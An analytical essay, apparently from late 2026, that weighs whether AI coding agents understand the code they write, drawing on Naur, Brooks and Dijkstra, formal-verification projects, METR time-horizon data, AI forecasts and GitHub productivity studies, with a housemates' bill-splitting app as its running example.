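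By this standard, a programmer who has the theory of the housemates' app can say which part of household life each piece of code deals with, and which parts the app rightly ignores. She can also explain why the code is written as it is. When the housemates want something new, such as support for a guest who stays for a week, she can see how it resembles what the app already handles and fit it in neatly. Naur held that no documentation could contain all of this knowledge.

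His main evidence was a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. One group had written a good one, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, long design notes and the first group's advice. In several major cases it still proposed patches that ignored facilities the notes discussed at length and would have ruined the design. Members of the first group saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Later, other programmers took over the extended compiler without that advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made that structure useless.

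Naur also described a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines of code. Programmers who had worked on it since its design found faults using little more than the code and what they already knew, while other programmers regularly got stuck despite having full documentation and guidance. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running, and that reviving the theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible".

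This looks bad for coding agents. An agent usually starts a new session with only the code and any notes from earlier sessions, so it is in the second group's position every time. It can run the program and experiment with it, but the second group could do that too.

Naur thought a program could not be revived once the team that understood it had gone. He argued that nobody can write down rules for seeing how a new demand resembles an old one, just as nobody can write down rules for recognising a face or a tune. Neural networks now recognise both without anyone having written such rules, so his argument counts against a machine that follows explicit rules but leaves open what a machine can learn from examples. His evidence is also thin. He complained that advocates of programming methods had no controlled experiments to support them, but he had none himself. He advised discarding the text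 of such a program and letting a new team solve the problem afresh, which costs much less when AI writes the code.

*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) argues that "the hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it." Brooks, who had managed the development of a huge operating system at IBM, divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. The essential difficulty is working out a precise and detailed set of interlocking ideas, such as what a housemate is, what a bill covers and what happens when the housemates change during a billing period. The accidental difficulty is expressing those ideas in a form a computer can run.

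His argument has a simple arithmetical core. If a fraction e of the work is essential, and a new tool makes the rest s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (e + (1 − e)/s)

If half the work is essential, a tool that makes the other half instantaneous only doubles the speed. For a tenfold gain, the essential part must be at most a tenth of the work, and Brooks did not believe it was that small. He considered artificial intelligence as a possible exception and dismissed it, though he was thinking of systems that applied rules collected from human experts.

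The formula assumes that tools help only with the accidental part. A language model can also work on the essential part, for instance by asking the housemates what should happen when someone moves out. Brooks thought that clients do not know what they want and cannot specify a modern program correctly until they have tried some versions of it, so he recommended rapid prototypes. An agent could show the housemates working versions of all four rules in one afternoon, and Clara would quickly find out which rules she objected to.

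A third argument concerns the language people use to make requests. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1979) argued that instructing computers in Dutch or English would not make life easier, because formal symbols rule out many kinds of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native languages. He thought that Greek mathematics stopped advancing because it relied on words and pictures, and that modern mathematics progressed because of symbols that let schoolchildren do what once took genius.

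The instruction "Split the bill fairly" supports Dijkstra, because it does not determine what Clara owes. Anyone who writes the rule in code has to decide how to calculate her share, since the program must produce a number. Dijkstra also suspected that machines programmed in everyday language would be as difficult to make as to use. They were difficult to make, but millions of people now use them easily, so he seems to have been wrong about their use. The ambiguity he worried about remains, but it is harder to see. The agent still picks a rule for Clara when it writes the formal code, and a housemate who cannot read code may not notice that there was a choice.

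Naur, Brooks and Dijkstra make a good case that somebody has to know what a program is for, but they do not show that this has to be whoever writes the code. Missing information can also easily be mistaken for missing understanding. Even the best programmer could not deduce what three strangers had agreed about electricity. But she would realise that the question matters and ask it, which an agent can fail to do even when it writes perfect code.

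### Checks in place of understanding

The case against premise 1 starts from the fact that programs can be run and tested. A test for the app might require the shares to add up to the bill. A first version that charges everyone €33.33 fails by a cent, but an agent that doesn't understand what money is for can still keep changing the code until the test passes.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, generalised this in *Verifiability* (2025), writing that older software automates what people can specify, while neural networks automate what people can verify. A network becomes very good at a task it can practise, which means it must be able to start again, make a great many attempts, and have each one scored automatically.

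The leftover cent meets all three conditions. Clara's share meets none of them well, because the housemates can't repeat June, would not consider thousands of proposals, and have no program that scores their sense of fairness. Karpathy therefore expected models to improve quickly in code and mathematics, possibly beyond the best experts, and more slowly in work that combines context with common sense. A model may still do such work well, but it has to generalise from what it practised, and Karpathy's comment on whether it would was "fingers crossed".

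Karpathy's rule is about training, but checks can also replace understanding when a model is used. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), by the sceptic Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues, describes a design in which a language model guesses a plan and separate programs check it. If the plan fails, the model receives the criticism and guesses again. Kambhampati's *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) praises the models' "amazing idea generation capabilities" but denies that they reason, since the guarantee that a plan is correct comes entirely from the checker.

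Suppose each guess has a probability q of being right, the guesses are independent, and the checker never makes a mistake. The system then needs 1/q guesses on average, which is 2 for a good model with q = 0.5 and 100 for a poor one with q = 0.01. The answer that finally passes is equally correct in both cases, so whatever understanding the model has affects only how many guesses the system needs.

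This is a strong reply to premise 1, but it has two limits. First, if q is small enough, no budget will suffice. Someone who typed characters at random would never produce the housemates' app, so a useful guesser must already know a great deal about programs, whatever one calls that knowledge. Second, somebody has to write the checker. Kambhampati and his colleagues let the model help users fill in incomplete specifications, but leave the final checking to people and other programs.

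Some faults in the housemates' app are easier for a check to catch than others. The missing cent breaks a requirement that anyone would write down. Other faults break rules that people take for granted and so never state. If Clara deletes her account and the €60 Ben owes her disappears too, the app is plainly wrong, but the shares still add up and nothing crashes. For June, nobody has chosen among the four possible rules, so the app has no rule to break.

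Coding agents often write their own tests, which helps with the first kind of fault but much less with the last. An agent that assumes equal shares will write code that charges Clara €33.33 and a test that expects €33.33, so the test will pass. A second model may catch the error, or it may make the same assumption. Clara can probably check her share most reliably, but she will see it only after the app has billed her.

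### Errors in long tasks

Building a large program takes many steps, and one bad step can spoil it, as one illegal move spoils a Tower of Hanoi solution. If errors are independent and never corrected, n steps that each succeed with probability p all succeed with probability pⁿ, so a model could be excellent at each step and still almost always fail at a long project. At 99% per step, 100 steps all succeed about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. At 99.9% per step, those figures are about 90% and 37%.

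A coding agent can go back and correct its errors, unlike someone who has to recite a long list of moves. Suppose it makes an error in 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of these errors. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an error behind, so 100 steps succeed about 90% of the time, even though the model makes errors just as often. If it caught and repaired every error, 100 steps would always succeed and would take about 101 attempts on average.

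Noticing mistakes therefore matters as much as avoiding them. Ryle, as Naur explains, thought that acting intelligently includes being able to detect and correct one's own lapses. An agent that corrects itself only when a test fails relies on whoever wrote the test for part of that ability.

Whether an error escapes also depends on its type. The test always catches the lost cent but never the wrong rule for Clara. If one step in a thousand involves a silent misreading like this, which tests can't catch, a project of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of avoiding them all. Repairs can also cause new faults, as in Sutskever's story of the model that kept replacing one bug with another.

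Errors also aren't independent. Suppose the agent decides early on that every housemate stays for whole months. The database then has no place for a moving date, the screens have no field for one, and each later step is correct given that decision. This is a single error in the formula, but by the time anyone notices, fixing it means changing most of the app.

### Whether models know what code does

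To make such a change, an agent needs to know what the existing code does. One way to test this is to show a model a short function and ask for its output without letting it run anything. A model that follows the housemates' code should predict that splitting 10,000 cents among three people gives 3,334, 3,333 and 3,333. *CRUXEval* (Gu et al., 2024) applied this test to 800 short Python functions. GPT-4 predicted 81% of the outputs correctly when it wrote out intermediate steps. It scored 75% when it had to work backwards from an output to a suitable input.

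Another test rewrites code without changing what it does, for example by exchanging two names throughout a program. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone et al., 2023) gave models Python code that began by swapping the names of two standard functions. The models tended to ignore the swap, and larger models were often worse. They had learned what usually follows each name and did not adjust to its new meaning.

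People also trust names too much. In 1976, according to Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers for calling a part of their program "UNDERSTAND" and then believing that it did. He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they were still convinced. The same test applies to a function called "fair_split", whose name is not evidence that it splits anything fairly.

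Unfamiliar programming languages make a harder test, because a model cannot rely on millions of examples. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested leading models on simple problems in deliberately strange languages that hardly anyone uses. Models that solved 85% to 95% of standard problems in ordinary languages solved at most 11% of these. Most people would also struggle, since some of the languages were designed to be awkward to use. The result may already be out of date, since scores rose quickly on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

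The newest evidence comes from real programs and is more favourable to the models. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about logic bugs, in which software breaks unstated rules about how it should work, as when the debt vanished with Clara's account. Automated tools seldom detect these bugs, because they look for crashes and similar failures. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. To find such a bug, a model needs some idea of what the program should do, which nobody has written down for it. Finding logic bugs is therefore a better test of understanding than predicting an output, though a model that finds some may still miss many others.

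*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a similar case. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate one of the company's programs into the formal language Lean. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of corrections. Some fixed race conditions, which are faults that depend on which of two events happens first, as when two people pay the same bill at once. They are hard to find by testing because the program usually works. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but deny that such a run shows the rest of the code is correct.

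### Proofs for 123 libraries

Showing that a program works on every input requires a formal proof, which covers all the inputs its statement includes. Tests check only particular inputs, and testing every possible one is impractical even when the input is only five bytes long, because five bytes can take about a trillion forms (256⁵).

Until recently, proofs about software took too much work for almost everyone. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives two famous examples. The proof for CompCert, a compiler, took about three person-years, and the one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about twenty. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of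 code that other programs use.

According to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software strange inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that software converted the existing crash tests into formal statements. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the compiled program fail, and the proof checker Rocq verified the proofs. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the crash tests had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

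Kambhampati could count this as a success for his design, since a model proposed the proofs and a separate program accepted or rejected them. It also seems unlikely that 600,000 lines would pass a strict checker unless something in the model tracked what the instructions did. These two interpretations are compatible, because we can trust the proofs on account of the checker and still take their existence as evidence that the model follows code rather well.

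The guarantees are narrower than the phrase "formally verified" suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 specific entry points to the libraries and hold for a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip. If the model differs from the real machine, the proof may not apply to that machine. Most personal computers and servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presents what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof to cover a complete run of an x86 Linux program of this sort, so similar guarantees may soon be available for x86.

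Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, welcomes the new proofs but wants people to stop calling whole programs verified. A proof establishes particular properties, and it depends on definitions, a model of the machine and a proof checker, any of which may be wrong. CompCert and seL4 both turned out to have bugs, although experts had examined them for years. Nobody can give that much attention to the many proofs that AI now produces. Keles also observes that correctness is easier to define deep inside a system than near its users. He compares a database to a car's engine and the user interface to its seat, for which there is no formula.

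The choice of property explains much of the project's success. Hardly anyone wants a program to crash, so Claude could work on 123 libraries without anyone first establishing what each was for. OpenNET mentions a more ambitious proof, that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows its published standard. That was possible because people had agreed on the standard and written it down decades earlier. Brooks said in 1986 that even perfect verification shows only that a program meets its specification, and that arriving at the specification is the hardest part. Tolmach and Klaus think that arriving at the specification has become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying this, but the housemates' app supports their view.

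Part of that app is very easy to prove correct. Let T be the bill in cents, n the number of people, q the whole number of cents in T/n, and r the number of cents left over. If r people pay q + 1 cents and the others pay q, the total is

r(q + 1) + (n − r)q = nq + r = T

This holds for every bill and any number of housemates, so no cent can go missing. For June, r is 1, and the proof is valid whether Anna, Ben or Clara pays the extra cent. Claude could also prove that the app follows any of the four rules for Clara's last month, but the housemates would need to say which one they meant. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes Karpathy describing a similar difficulty in his work with agents, where he felt he was becoming the bottleneck in "knowing what are we trying to build".

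## What each side predicts AI will build for users

In the best-known forecast about AI and code, people still decide what to build. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to specify what app they wanted and make the main design decisions. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* quotes the passage in full and notes that people often misread it, partly by dropping the "might".

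Amodei expects that AI will soon be what he calls "powerful AI", which he has described as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* concludes that it will probably not arrive by the date his company forecast. But the 90% forecast could come true with much less capable AI. Even Subbarao Kambhampati, who denies that the models reason, could have made that forecast, because code is easy to check.

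### Lines written, lines merged and work replaced

Whether Amodei was right depends on what counts as "the code". About seven months after his forecast, Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote roughly half of the lines merged at Anthropic, meaning those added to the shared version of a program. The share was closer to 90% if it included useful scripts that programmers run once and throw away. A few teams had reached 90% of merged lines. Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this to "many teams".

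Neither share measures how much work AI has replaced. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines of code a day. If she keeps writing them and an agent adds 900 lines for charts and experiments she wouldn't otherwise have written, AI writes 90% of the code but replaces none of her work. If the agent instead writes 90 of her usual 100 lines, AI still writes 90% of the code, but it has replaced most of her coding.

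Redwood guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, the company's engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. A reader objected that good companies review code before merging it, and would have expected at least a fourfold gain. By Brooks's arithmetic, a fourfold gain is possible only if writing code takes at least three-quarters of an engineer's time. Amodei has complained that people thought his forecast had failed because Anthropic had not fired 90% of its engineers. The complaint is fair, since he had not predicted that it would.

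By January 2026, the shares of code written by AI were higher. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, said that AI had written all of his code for more than two months and "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reports that an Anthropic spokesperson gave a lower figure.

| Code | When | Share written by AI |
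|---|---|---|
| Merged lines at Anthropic (Redwood's estimate) | Autumn 2025 | about 50% |
| All useful code at Anthropic (Redwood's estimate) | Autumn 2025 | closer to 90% |
| Code at Anthropic (spokesperson) | January 2026 | 70–90% |
| Claude Code's own code | January 2026 | about 90% |
| Code at Microsoft (its chief executive) | April 2025 | about 30% |
| Python functions on GitHub from the United States (study in *Science*) | January 2026 | about 29% |

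Amodei's 90% forecast was therefore wrong for the industry when it came due in September 2025, and probably wrong for his own company. *2025 in AI predictions*, which scores forecasts from that year, also marks it false and adds that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. Redwood thought Anthropic would need nine to fifteen months instead of three to six, and the spokesperson's range fits that. The Microsoft and GitHub figures are close to the right date for judging the forecast, but they are too old to describe the industry in December 2026, when the share is probably much higher.

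At Davos in January 2026, Amodei made a bolder forecast, that the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI doing most or all of software engineering end to end. This forecast is about AI replacing work, and it looks unlikely to come true by its deadline of January 2027. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's November figures, in which the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models.

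In autumn 2025, OpenAI set itself the easier target of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the target. Such an intern carries out well-defined research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and judge the results.

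### AI 2027 and the length of tasks

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which coding agents speed up AI research, which produces better agents that speed it up further. Traders on one prediction market, *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans*, bet on whether AI will be better at coding than every living person by January 2027. To count, an agent must be able to replace any developer in all technical work outside AI research, including designing and monitoring systems. If that happened, the main limit on new software would be what people could think to ask for.

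The scenario treats intelligence as a general ability that grows faster once machines do the research. People who expect this often cite a chart from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It measures a model by how long its tasks would take a person, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score.
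2. Skilled professionals attempt most of them, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks, METR has to estimate the time.
3. A model attempts each task about six times.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.

The fitted curve can be written as

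P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls h the 50% time horizon. It measures difficulty, and an agent usually finishes a task it can do several times faster than a person.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points give β ≈ 0.8, and the same curve gives GPT-5 about a 26% chance on an eight-hour task and a 99% chance only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, so the half-minute figure is only a rough guide. Still, it shows that a model with a horizon of over two hours is far from reliable on two-hour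 tasks.

The 50% horizon has grown very quickly:

| Reported | Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a working week |

The last value comes from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the same value, citing The Information, and adds that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. The longest horizons are the least certain. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update added much longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for the new set are estimates.

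To extrapolate, forecasters assume that the doubling continues. If the horizon is H₀ now and doubles every d months, then after m months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(m/d)

If the length of task AI can complete starts at 40 hours, or one working week, and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches about 400 hours after one year and 4,000 hours, or two working years, after two. If it doubles every seven months, as METR originally estimated, it reaches about 130 hours after one year and 430 after two. A roughly twofold difference in doubling time therefore produces a ninefold difference in predicted task length after two years.

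Forecasts from this trend have been both too low and too high. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Seven weeks later Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66. Cotra then guessed that agents would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. A working week is well above the first forecast and well below the second. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the fast trend would slow in 2026 or 2027 as companies ran out of room to increase spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). By November it had not slowed.

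### Reasons to doubt the extrapolation

The past trend is fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to include uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

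But multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor does not always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but not the growth since GPT-5, which came in the range where longer tasks are harder.

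A sceptic can object more strongly to the choice of tasks. METR designed them to be self-contained and easy to score, and most jobs are neither. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in METR's original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which was closer to real work. Those models are now old, but the difference between clean and messy work has lasted, and OpenAI's figures give some idea of its size. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours and its curve is as steep as GPT-5's, it should succeed on almost 90% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents managed 46% on research tasks of about that length.

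*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success. On real work, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while extrapolations of METR's chart gave values 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam reconstructed the extrapolated values from an index of benchmark scores instead of using METR's own measurements, so the gaps are weaker evidence against METR than their size suggests. Some of the tasks employees set may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, the shorter horizons are probably a better starting point for predicting what AI will do at work.

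METR's November update also tested models' judgement. Models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Their evaluations had improved, however, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above" it for Claude Opus 5.5.

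Extrapolating from METR's chart to software for users therefore requires assuming that skill at tasks a program can score carries over to tasks it cannot. People who think the models understand what they are doing have a reason to expect this. People who credit the models' success to training on checked answers lack that reason, and can accept every data point on METR's chart while rejecting the forecast.

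Even a correct forecast would mean different things to different users. A reader of Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* notes that a system with a 50% success rate is transformative for a developer who reviews its work and keeps what is good, but a disaster for a company that sends the output straight to customers. Most people who want an app but can't read code are closer to the company's situation, unless they can tell whether the app works by using it.

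### AI 2027 so far

The early predictions in *AI 2027* were too high. According to a commenter in tdo's thread, it predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, by the end of August 2025, but the best score was 75%. Another commenter read its curve as predicting that AI would do four-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of that year. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model METR had measured by then, could do five-hour tasks only half the time, so its reliability on four-hour tasks was almost certainly well below 80%.

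Two assessments of the scenario in November 2026 reached opposite conclusions. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises the findings of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Mowshowitz puts this several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Two weeks later, Naam calculated that the scenario overstated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

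Both claims could be right, because research can speed up a good deal even if agents succeed reliably only on short pieces of it. Outsiders can't easily judge the first claim, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The forecast about programmers has only weeks left to come true, and an agent that fails three-quarters of one company's difficult coding tasks is not yet better than every living developer.

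Many people who doubt such dates still believe the models will become intelligent. When Redwood judged Amodei's forecast wrong, its analyst's median guess was still that a leading AI company would fully automate research engineering around the start of 2032.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the fullest argument for slower change in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published in the same month as *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. After developers invent a better model, someone has to turn it into products, and people and organisations have to learn to use them and rearrange their work. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners changed the layout of the buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying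 tasks for AI and supervising it.

This forecast could hold even if the models are intelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which machines will leave people behind, and they think test results are a poor guide to how soon a system will change the economy. For software, they would expect a long delay between when an agent can write a bank's payment system and when a bank lets it. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that METR's more creative tests were a welcome change and that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

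The essay's prediction is difficult to evaluate because its timeline spans decades. The rapid adoption of coding agents is some evidence against it, though programmers are the easiest case because they like new tools, can check the results, and often don't need permission. A better test would be how quickly agents take over software in hospitals or tax offices, where few of these conditions hold.

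### The bet on 10,000 lines

In May 2022, Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet on what AI would be unable to do by 2029. One of the five tasks was to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert user (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). Joining code from existing libraries would not count.

The same task is one of ten in a bet that Marcus made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Judges acceptable to both men will decide, and may allow about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort for each task. A separate system for each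 task would not count, because the bet is about generality.

At those odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him 17% in January 2025. For him to win, AI can fail at most two of the tasks, which include Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries. If it fails at the books and the screenplays, it has to succeed at everything else, including the bug-free code.

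The bet is still open. Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* judges him correct, though it says AI could perhaps do the reading task. In 2026, models came closer to doing other tasks. They now learn unfamiliar games, which is one task, and write proofs that a computer can check, which is part of another.

The programming task may be the hardest to judge. The person who runs a prediction market on it, *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, calls "bug-free" silly and untestable, so will accept a lower standard. In July 2025, traders gave AI an 80% chance of meeting that lower standard by the end of 2029. A formal proof would not always settle this, because the bet allows the request to come from a non-expert, who may leave out details. If the housemates' app charges Clara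 for days after she moved out, the judges would have to decide whether that is a bug or a case her housemates never specified.

### Software without a shop

Other forecasts are more about whether people will keep choosing from the same products than about who writes the code. In 2020, before chatbots could program, the writer Robin Sloan compared an app he had made for his own family to a home-cooked meal. Nolan reports that technology companies now argue that people with little or no technical skill will build products by describing them. The strongest version of this forecast is that personal software will replace applications people buy.

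In November 2025 researchers at Google described "generative UI", in which a model answers questions by generating interfaces. People who expect these to replace fixed interfaces think everyone will see screens suited to what they are doing at that moment. In November 2023 Bill Gates forecast that by late 2028 people would not need different apps for different tasks, because they would tell their device what they wanted. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in December 2024, without giving a firm date, that business applications would probably collapse into AI agents, since most are databases with rules on top and the agents could take over the rules.

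The three housemates would split their bills differently in each of these futures. With personal software, Anna describes an app once, and she, Ben and Clara use it every month. With a generated interface, Clara asks what she owes for June and gets a page where she can change her moving date and see her share update. An assistant reads the bill, works out the shares and asks each housemate for the money.

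Each step requires more of the model. The housemates can try Anna's app for a month and have an agent fix any problems. Nobody tests Clara's page before she relies on it, so the model has to get it right every time. The assistant also has to know what the housemates would consider fair, or know when to ask, and it may move their money before anyone notices a mistake. Someone sceptical that models understand could therefore expect a lot of personal software and still doubt that assistants will make apps unnecessary.

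Simon Willison, an English programmer, is close to that position. In 2023 he called language models a calculator for words, and in 2025 he told readers to ignore the hype about AGI because the models were still fancy autocomplete. Yet he has published more than a hundred small web tools that models wrote for him, and he thinks everyone should be able to automate tedious tasks with a computer without learning to program. He can usually tell at once whether the tools work, as with Mollick's games.

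The expansive forecasts also conflict with one another. One person who is sure that the models are intelligent may expect millions of new programs, while another who is equally sure may expect users to stop noticing programs at all. If an assistant settles a user's bills, for example, the user has no reason to make an app for that.

### The convenience objection

Someone could accept the strongest claims about the models' intelligence and still expect few people to make their own software. Restaurants do well even though most people can cook. On this view, users pay for convenience as much as for code. They want a product that already works, someone to complain to when it stops working, and the same tool everybody else uses.

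Suppose the housemates could buy a bill-splitting app for €3 a month. If Anna spends five hours describing, checking and repairing her own, and values her time at €15 an hour, she has used €75 worth of time, enough to pay for 25 months of the bought app. A better model would reduce the hours spent on repairs, but it would do little to shorten the time three people need to agree on what Clara should pay. The bought app spares them that argument because it comes with a rule, and people often accept a rule just because it is already there. When Clara moves into a new flat, her new housemates may use the same app.

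Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, applied a version of this argument to machines in February 2026, when fear of AI had driven down software companies' share prices. He said that even a robot with general intelligence would use existing tools instead of reinventing them. An agent that needs to keep accounts can open an accounting program that already handles the tax rules and that the auditor knows. On this view, more capable AI could increase demand for shared software.

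The objection is weakest where no suitable product exists. A choir that wants to seat its singers by voice, height and shared rides home will not find an app for that, because too few people would pay for one. A program that saves the choir's secretary an hour a week could make up for Anna's five hours in five weeks. Personal software could therefore become very common without replacing many of the products people buy.

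Convenience doesn't protect existing products from assistants either. Someone who finds it too much trouble to describe an app may also find it too much trouble to open one, and would rather just tell an assistant to "split the electricity bill". Whether that person chooses a bought app or an assistant depends on how often the assistant gets the bill wrong.

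## What AI-built software has amounted to so far

Some of these forecasts can now be checked against what programmers have produced with coding agents. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted successive kinds of AI tool. Together the tools raised the number of commits (saved changes to a program) by 180% and the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%. Releases, the packaged versions that other people can install, rose by only 30%.

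Developers often take up a new tool just as they start a busy spell, which would make any tool look effective. The three economists therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active on the same date one year earlier. Using the earlier year also kept undetected AI users out of the comparison group. As a check, they ran the same comparison on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, and developers who took up Docker, a tool for packaging programs, made about 23% more commits in the long run. Busy spells might explain a small part of the 180%, but not most of it.

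The study covers three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types. Some agents work alongside a programmer who watches and approves what they do. Others work on a task independently and then submit a pull request, a set of changes for somebody to review and merge into the program.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside | Agents working unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
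| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | no estimate |

Each headline figure is the sum of its row, so the 180% for commits is roughly 36 + 109 + 34. The 30% for releases has only two parts, because unattended agents cannot publish a release and the team could not isolate their contribution to releases. The first two kinds of tool alone raised commits by about 145% and releases by 30%, which is still a very large gap.

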